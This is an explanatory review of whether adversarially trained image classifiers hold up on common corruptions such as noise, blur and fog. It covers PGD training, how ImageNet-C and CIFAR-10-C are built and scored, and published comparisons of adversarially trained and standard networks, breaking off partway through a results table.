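# How adversarially trained image classifiers perform on noise, blur, weather and other corruptions they were not trained on

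## What adversarial training protects against, and why corruptions are a different test

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to keep giving the right label when someone has slightly altered a picture to fool them. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that learns from labelled photographs to give a picture one label, such as "frog" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most of the research uses the datasets CIFAR-10, which has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

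Classifiers are also used on images that nobody has tampered with but that are grainy, out of focus, greyed by fog, or blocky from heavy compression. Researchers imitate these faults with short hand-written programs. The imitations are called hand-coded corruptions (or common corruptions), and researchers use them to build test sets such as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training may also help a classifier with these images, but nothing in the method guarantees it.

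### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes of the same size do much less harm. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

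*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of the difference. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the n values in an image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the total. If the weights have average size m, the total rises by εmn. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and for weights of roughly equal size their typical effect is only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and √n is about 55. The attacker's shifts therefore change the total about 55 times as much as random shifts of the same size typically do. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work,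 and it did work on the networks they attacked.

### The training objective

The obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data. The version that most later work follows comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with correct label y. Adversarial training lets an attacker move first:

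minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it.

The protection depends on S, which researchers nearly always define by a size limit, the perturbation radius ε. They measure size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

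*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench's tracks use the usual radii, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The radii are given as fractions of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 is eight of those steps, about 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of half the range in one colour value, or of a little over two steps in each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

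### One step of the attack

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). (Since the attacker wants the loss to rise, the method in fact climbs.) For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the image, shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps this direction and discards the magnitude. Each value then moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π brings any value more than ε from its original back within that limit.

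Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven such steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. If a colour value is 120 in the original photograph, the attacker may change it to anything from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 127. A second step in the same direction would raise it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. All the other values move at the same time, and the algorithm recomputes the gradient before each step because the best direction can change.

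*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes two ways an ℓ2 attack differs from an ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, so values with more influence on the loss change more. Its projection then scales down the whole change if the total length exceeds ε.

After the last step, the training algorithm adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. Then it takes the next batch of images and attacks the updated network. The alterations therefore change as the classifier changes, unlike fixed noise added to the photographs.

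Goodfellow and colleagues had used a faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of full size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this method is designed for speed rather than for finding the smallest damaging change. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, a network could learn to resist the one-step attack and still fail against PGD.

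### What the protection amounts to

If the inner maximum is small for a given image, no change in S can fool the classifier on that image, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. However, PGD finds a damaging change but cannot prove that it is the worst one, and training does not succeed on every image. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later models do much better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, whose entries run to 2024, reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks.

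NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among three families of defence that have proven resilient, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing each robust model with an ordinarily trained one of the same architecture. Where an exact match existed, the robust models averaged 7.9 points less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

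The training objective does not cover perturbations outside S. Mądry and colleagues tested their handwritten-digit network against the same kind of attack it was trained on but at larger radii, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the training radius. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that robustness under an ℓp limit (the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) does not imply robustness to more realistic threats. It defends the limits as a well-defined place to start.

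### Worst case and average case

Corruption tests measure something else. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe both quantities through the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong:

- Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than ε from the nearest point of E.
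- Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image lies outside E.

A classifier fails the adversarial test on a photograph if it misclassifies even one image close to it. Corruption robustness depends instead on how common errors are among the corrupted images, whether or not those are close to the original. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes the same distinction. It defines corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over a set of corruption functions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. These functions, such as fog, are not tailored to the classifier being tested.

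Average-case and worst-case performance also call for different kinds of testing. Random sampling can estimate an average, often with a few hundred or a few thousand draws, as Carlini and colleagues note, but it cannot estimate a worst case. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as an average-case approach that is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training as a worst-case approach that is robust but conservative.

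Training against the worst change in S also protects against random changes in S. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial training can be read as minimising an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise that moves each value by at most ε. If the most damaging change of up to 8/255 per value doesn't alter the predicted label, no random change within that limit will either. But most of the corruptions in the test sets far exceed the limit.

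### How large the corruptions are

For a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, the largest change within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255. The ℓ2 length of this change is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74.

Gaussian noise shifts each value in an image by a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In an image with n values, the noise nearly always has a length close to σ√n. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3072, that is about 5.54, more than three times the maximum allowed to the attacker in training. The noise also breaks the ℓ∞ limit, since about three quarters of the values move by more than 8/255. So a perfect score against the training attack would still give no direct assurance of accuracy on this noise.

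The same applies to corruptions other than noise. Kireev and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 length of each of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C at five severities. The table compares some of their measurements with the training limits.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Usual ℓ2 training radius | 0.5 |
| Largest change within the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Defocus blur, mildest to strongest | 0.43 to 2.98 |
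| Gaussian noise, mildest to strongest | 2.19 to 5.34 |
| Fog, mildest to strongest | 2.81 to 10.20 |
| Brightness, mildest to strongest | 2.26 to 12.95 |

Of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, 69 have an average length above 1.74, and only one, the mildest defocus blur, averages below 0.5. A corruption shorter than 1.74 can still exceed the ℓ∞ limit, because blur mainly changes pixels along edges, where a few values may change a lot.

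A corruption's length, meaning its distance from the original image, is only a rough guide to how much it harms accuracy. Fog and brightness changes have similar lengths, yet Kireev and colleagues found that fog reduces accuracy far more. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, is shorter at its strongest setting (4.76) than at its mildest (7.37). A large distance shows that the training objective does not cover a corruption, but the classifier may still perform well on it.

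### Why anyone expected the protection to carry over

People who deploy a classifier cannot list in advance every kind of degradation it will meet, so protection learned from one kind of change is useful in practice only if it extends to others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives into a shower of confetti. A person who has never seen confetti still recognises the objects behind it, and ideally the car would too. Training on known degradations did not give their networks this ability. The networks beat human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) performed at chance level on uniform noise, which looks much the same to people.

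In security, too, a defence has to work against attacks it was not trained on, because real attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small ℓp changes or to a single method, as Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*.

Adversarial training looked like a candidate for this wider protection because it does not depend on a list of expected faults. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not either. This holds for any randomness the adversary could have reproduced. An adversary that can change each colour value by at most eight steps cannot produce fog, so for fog the argument must also assume that a network which ignores small adversarial changes has learned something about objects that still holds under large, accidental ones.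 Ford and colleagues gave a geometric reason to believe something similar for noise, and argued that robustness to adversaries and robustness to corruptions should improve together.

The method itself gives reason to doubt that adversarial training helps with corruptions. Ordinary data augmentation, such as shifting or mirroring the training photographs, uses changes that a classifier is likely to encounter, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, are unlikely to occur naturally. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images, and a classifier that starts eight points behind on those must lose eight points fewer than its rival on corrupted images to match it.

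In 2021, Kireev and colleagues still found no consensus in the literature on whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions at all. The experiments have to establish whether training a classifier against the worst change within a small radius makes it more accurate, on average, than a standard model of the same kind on much larger changes that it never saw in training. The answer could well differ between noise and fog, or between a training radius of 8/255 and a smaller one.

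## How the corruption benchmarks are built and scored

Most experiments on adversarial training and corruptions use the same few test sets, so their results depend on which corruptions the builders of those sets chose to imitate and how strong they made them. The results also depend on which of two common scores is used, because the two can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

### ImageNet-C

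Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which classifiers do not train on. They wrote 15 corruption programs and ran each on every image at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), producing 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Graininess in low light |
| | Shot noise | Chance variation in the light reaching the sensor |
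| | Impulse noise | Bit errors, which turn scattered values to an extreme |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera out of focus |
| | Glass blur | A frosted window |
| | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly |
| | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| | Fog | Fog |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast | Poor or harsh lighting |
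| | Elastic | Stretching and squeezing of small regions |
| | Pixelate | Enlarging a low-resolution image |
| | JPEG | Heavy file compression |

Real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength, so many of the programs include some randomness. For example, every foggy image has its own cloud. Papers agree less on how to group the corruptions than on which ones to include. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) puts brightness under digital rather than weather, so two papers' "weather" averages may cover different corruptions.

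### How the programs work

The settings below come from an adapted copy of the original code included in the Python library YAMLE. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

Shot noise simulates the chance variation in the number of photons a sensor counts, which occurs even under steady light. The program multiplies each colour value by a number c, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution whose average is that product, and divides the count by c. A Poisson count with average k has a standard deviation of √k. At severity 1, c is 60, so a mid-grey value of 0.5 has an average count of 30 and a typical error of √30/60, or about 0.09. At severity 5, c is 3, so the average count is 1.5, the typical error is about 0.41, and more than one in five of these mid-grey values drops to zero.

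Defocus blur imitates an unfocused lens, which spreads each point of light into a disc. It replaces each pixel with the average of a disc of pixels around it. The disc's radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5, so the number of pixels averaged rises from about 29 to more than 300.

For fog, the program first draws a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating random landscapes. The algorithm starts from widely spaced grid points, sets the middle of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random amount, and fills in the points between in the same way. It then halves the spacing, shrinks the random amount and repeats until every pixel has a value. The result has large soft patches with finer wisps inside them. For an image whose brightest value is 1, the foggy value is (x + f·p)/(1 + f), where x is the original colour value, p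 is the cloud's value at that pixel and f is the fog strength. The strength rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5, so the photograph keeps 40% of its own contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. The contrast corruption, which pulls every value towards the image's average, also leaves 40% of the contrast at severity 1 but only 5% at severity 5.

Elastic distortion first tilts, shifts or stretches the whole picture slightly by moving three reference points at random. It then displaces individual pixels, smoothing the displacements so that neighbours move together. In the settings for CIFAR-sized images, severity 1 uses only the first step and moves the reference points by up to 2.6 pixels, while severity 5 moves them by less than one pixel and adds small local ripples. This probably explains why Kireev and colleagues measured a greater distance at severity 1 than at severity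 5. Moving a whole picture by two pixels changes many colour values without making the object hard to recognise.

JPEG corruption is the simplest. The program saves the image at a low quality setting, from 25 down to 7, and opens it again.

### Limits of the severity scale

The same severity level is harder for some corruptions than for others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. The 15 corruptions also count equally in the final score, regardless of how often each occurs in practice. Seven of them are noise or blur, so a training method that helps mainly with noise and blur has an advantage on ImageNet-C that it might not have on images of foggy roads.

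Corruption tests assume that an altered image keeps its original label, which is not always clearly true at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

The five fixed severity levels also leave gaps in the range of corruption they test. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared the fixed-level versions of nine corruptions with versions that sample the whole range of visible change. The continuous versions covered more of that range with a fifth as many images. The fixed levels can bias results towards strong changes, and they miss some weaknesses.

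### The rule against training on the test corruptions

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their paper. The 2019 version discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may also train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and use cropping and mirroring. They can tune a method before the final test on four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

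Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, measured the effect of breaking the rule against training on the test corruptions. They took a small network trained on handwritten digits and continued its training on corrupted digits. When they trained it on all 31 corruptions in their pool, its average accuracy on them reached 98.0%. When they trained it on 30 and tested it on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, so most of the apparent robustness came from training on the same corruptions used in the test.

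Adversarial training follows the rule against training on the test corruptions, because an attack generates the perturbations in its training images. Gaussian noise augmentation, the usual alternative, overlaps with one of the 15 test corruptions, and Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall scores. Probably none of the 15 is new to classifiers trained on huge collections of web images.

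### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let E(f, c, s) be the percentage of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = [ E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5) ] / [ E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5) ]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

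A classifier with a low clean error can have a good mCE even if corruptions hurt it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score, which measures how much the error rises:

Relative CE(f, c) = [ average error of f under c − clean error of f ] / [ average error of AlexNet under c − clean error of AlexNet ]

Here the averages are over the five severities. The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions.

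In an invented example with two corruptions, noise and fog, classifier A gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of images wrong at the five severities of noise, and the baseline gets 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100% wrong. The sums are 350 and 450, so A's corruption error for noise is 350/450, or 77.8%. The table gives the average error rates for both corruptions, which are also invented. Classifier B has a higher clean error, as adversarially trained models usually do.

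| Invented example | Clean error | Noise error | Fog error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier A | 25 | 70 | 50 | 70.1 | 85.7 |
| Classifier B | 40 | 65 | 70 | 79.9 | 70.6 |

A has the lower mCE, and B has the lower relative mCE. For relative CE under noise, A's error rises by 45 points, the same as the baseline's, while B's rises by only 25. But B's error on clean images is 15 points higher than A's, and B still makes more mistakes over the two corruptions combined.

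The effect can be large for real adversarially trained models. Suppose two classifiers make the same errors on every corrupted image, but one has a clean error 8.5 points higher, the average gap for ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey. With AlexNet's published error rates in the formula, that classifier's relative mCE is about 28 points lower. It would look far more robust only because it is worse on clean photographs. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a relative mCE of zero.

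So relative mCE cannot show by itself that adversarial training helps. Choosing a classifier for corrupted images requires the absolute error, and relative mCE mainly helps explain where that error comes from. Relative mCE also depends heavily on a few mild corruptions, because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under brightness changes but by almost 49 under impulse noise. One extra point of error on brightness therefore adds nearly four times as much to the score as one on impulse noise, compared with about 1.6 times as much in mCE.

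### The first results for standard models

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images. All the figures in the table are percentages.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
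| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

AlexNet scores 100 on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNet-50, a 2015 network design that many later studies use, scores 76.7 on mCE but 105 on relative mCE. Converting the published scores back to ordinary error rates, averaged over the 15 corruptions, gives about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. Their error rates on clean images were 43.5% and 23.9%, so corruption raised AlexNet's error by about 35 points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two, and that better accuracy explained most of the progress.

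That conclusion did not hold for every design. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but did better on both corruption scores, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 did better still. Changes in training improved the scores further. Hendrycks and Dietterich kept a leaderboard for ResNet-50, last updated in 2022, on which the best entry combined two kinds of data augmentation and had an mCE of 53.6. Its clean error was 24.2%, slightly worse than the standard model's. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an mCE of 70 would beat the standard ResNet-50 but fall well short of what other training methods had achieved by 2022.

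### The JPEG storage effect

Hendrycks and Dietterich published the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage, which people can hardly see. Ford and colleagues found that this damage can greatly affect the result. They trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian noise augmentation and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files.

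The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, for this network and a standard Inception v3.

| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Standard, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, noise training gains 27 points on Gaussian noise and loses about 6 each on fog and contrast. On the JPEG files, the gain shrinks to less than 4 points and both losses nearly disappear. A researcher who tested only on the JPEG files would conclude that noise training makes little difference. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to compression artefacts alone. Compression probably has this effect because JPEG discards some fine detail, so the noise no longer varies independently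 from pixel to pixel as it did in training.

The ImageNet-C repository strongly recommends its compressed files, because everyone then tests on identical images. Real cameras also usually compress their noisy pictures. But the files add compression to every corruption, which makes it harder to tell what a classifier resists. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore scored the compressed and uncompressed versions as separate corruptions wherever it had both, and found that compression had a marked effect. Noise scores on ImageNet-C from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same version.

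### CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C applies the same programs to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich released it as uncompressed arrays, which avoids the storage problem. Both evaluation and adversarial training take far less compute on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The corruption settings are milder because a 32-by-32 image has little detail to lose. The table shows their range from severity 1 to severity 5.

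| Setting | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise | 0.08 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Fog strength f | 1.5 to 3 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Contrast remaining | 40% to 5% | 75% to 15% |
| JPEG quality | 25 to 7 | 80 to 40 |

The strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C is only as strong as the mildest fog in ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is also closer in size to the training perturbations on CIFAR-10, where its standard deviation is 1.3 to 3.2 times the usual ℓ∞ training radius, than on ImageNet, where it is 5 to 24 times the usual radius. If adversarial training protects less against corruptions further from the training perturbations, CIFAR-10-C will show more of its benefit than ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in 2018 that robustness on 32-by-32 images does not predict robustness on larger ones.

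Studies on CIFAR-10-C often report plain accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a standard Wide ResNet that classifies about 95% of clean test images correctly, and found that its accuracy averaged 76.3% across the corruptions. The network reached 94.0% under brightness changes, 92.2% under contrast loss and 90.4% in fog, but only 59.3% under shot noise, 53.3% under impulse noise and 51.1% under glass blur. A new training method therefore has much more room to improve accuracy on noise and glass blur than on fog.

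Their average covers 15 corruptions but replaces two of the usual ones, Gaussian noise and frost, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the extra corruptions meant for tuning. Other papers average over all 19, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does for ImageNet-C. Small differences between averages from different papers therefore mean little. Comparing an adversarially trained model with a standard model within one paper is much safer.

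### Other test sets

MNIST-C does the same for MNIST, the handwritten digits on which many adversarial defences were first tested. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, dropping those that affected networks in much the same way as another. They set a single strength for each, chosen to cause errors while leaving the digit readable. Seven of the 15 are adapted from ImageNet-C. Others shift, rotate, shear or rescale the digit, draw a zigzag across it, or reduce it to outlines. These alter pixel values by very large amounts and look nothing like noise. A simple network with 99.22% accuracy on clean digits averaged 91.21% on MNIST-C, an elevenfold rise in errors. Shifting the digit did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 56.33%.

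ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published together with ImageNet-C, measures stability instead of accuracy. It consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The score is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames to which the classifier gives different labels. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, which was 58.0% for ResNet-50. When only the scale of the image changed, ResNet-18 gave neighbouring frames different labels 15.6% of the time. A classifier that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score, so the flip rate cannot replace an accuracy test. But the changes are small, like those in adversarial training, and are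 not tuned to the classifier, so they cover part of the range between adversarial attacks and severe corruptions such as severity-5 snow.

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface, and its fog is as thick over a nearby dog as over the hills behind it. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used the distance to each point in the scene. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

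I = R·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

where R is the clear colour value, A the colour of the fog, d the distance and β the fog's thickness. With β at 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own light and one 30 metres away keeps 5%. Distance also lets them blur only the background, or make near objects smear more than far ones when the camera moves. The set has 20 corruptions, including low-light noise and video compression, and a few of them do not use depth at all. Where ImageNet-C has a counterpart, Kar and colleagues matched the severities so that the images were equally similar to their originals on average.

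ImageNet has no distance measurements, so ImageNet-3DCC uses estimates from a separate network. Several classifiers from the robustness leaderboards did markedly worse on this set than on ImageNet-C. The overall trends were similar, but some differences between methods shrank. For example, ANT, which trains classifiers on noise that another network learns to make damaging, beat the augmentation method AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC. Two further sets address the same concern. ImageNet-C-bar uses corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-UA uses effects such as fog and snow that an attacker has optimised against the classifier.

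## Tests of existing adversarially trained models on corruptions

The easiest way to find out whether adversarial training helps with corruptions is to run an existing adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C and compare it with a standard model. Two early tests had opposite results. On CIFAR-10-C in 2019, an adversarially trained network was almost five points more accurate than a standard one, but on ImageNet-C in 2020, two adversarially trained networks were ten points less accurate than their standard counterparts.

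### A CIFAR-10 network

Ford and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against adversarial changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. Its accuracy averaged 80.9% across the corruptions, compared with 76.3% for the standard model. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change |
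|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 |
| Pixelate | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 |
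| Elastic | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 |

The adversarially trained network did better than the standard model on eight corruptions and worse on seven. Its four largest gains were on glass blur and the three kinds of noise, where the standard model was weakest, and its overall lead comes entirely from these four. On the other eleven, the standard model averages 83.4% and the adversarially trained one 81.9%. A benchmark with fewer noise corruptions could therefore have reversed the overall result.

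The adversarially trained network did better than the standard model on only three of the five blurs, and its average lead across the blurs other than glass blur was less than two points. The paper's appendix states that adversarial training is better on all the blurring corruptions, but this is in comparison with training on Gaussian noise.

The adversarially trained model had a lower clean accuracy than the standard model, 87.3% against about 95%. Corruption lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 19 points on average and the adversarially trained model's by about 6. On 13 of the 15 corruptions, the adversarially trained model lost fewer points than the standard one. Under the brightness corruption, for example, it was 6.9 points behind the standard model, compared with nearly 8 points behind on unaltered images.

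Fog and contrast loss are the two exceptions, and there the damage grows with severity.

| Severity | Contrast: standard | Contrast: adversarially trained | Fog: standard | Fog: adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 91.7 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 44.2 |

At severity 1, the adversarially trained network is about 8 points behind on both fog and contrast. This is roughly the gap on clean images, so mild fog adds little to it. At severity 5, the network is 30 points behind on contrast and 32 on fog. Later experiments link this weakness to the way fog and contrast loss change the broad, smooth parts of an image. Fog is much stronger in ImageNet-C, so these figures were already a reason to expect that an adversarially trained network would do badly on foggy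 ImageNet photographs.

Ford and colleagues could not test how adversarial training affects corruption robustness on ImageNet, because they knew of no openly available ImageNet network that withstood PGD attacks. The existing adversarially trained ones were barely more resistant to these attacks than standard models. Their ImageNet-C results are for a network trained on Gaussian noise, so it is a mistake to cite them as a finding about adversarial training.

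### Three ImageNet networks

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks from other groups. Two were a ResNet-50 and a larger ResNet-152, both trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The ResNet-152 also had an added layer meant to remove noise from its internal features.

The third was an AlexNet trained with universal adversarial training. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes a network to misclassify almost any image it is added to, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in per cent, with and without the three noise corruptions.

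| Network | Standard | Adversarially trained | Standard, without noise | Adversarially trained, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| AlexNet (universal) | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 23.1 |

Both ResNets lost about ten points, and the ResNet-152 lost more when noise was excluded. The adversarially trained AlexNet gained one point overall, but it was slightly worse than the standard AlexNet when noise was excluded.

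The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did poorly on corruptions even though its defence against adversarial attack worked. Rusak and colleagues attacked both it and a standard ResNet-50 with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step. The standard network's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 18.1%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%.

The next table shows accuracy on each corruption, with the standard model's number first in each cell and the adversarially trained model's second.

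| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | AlexNet (universal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 → 20.5 | 35.7 → 35.2 | 11.4 → 20.1 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 → 19.1 | 34.3 → 34.4 | 10.6 → 19.1 |
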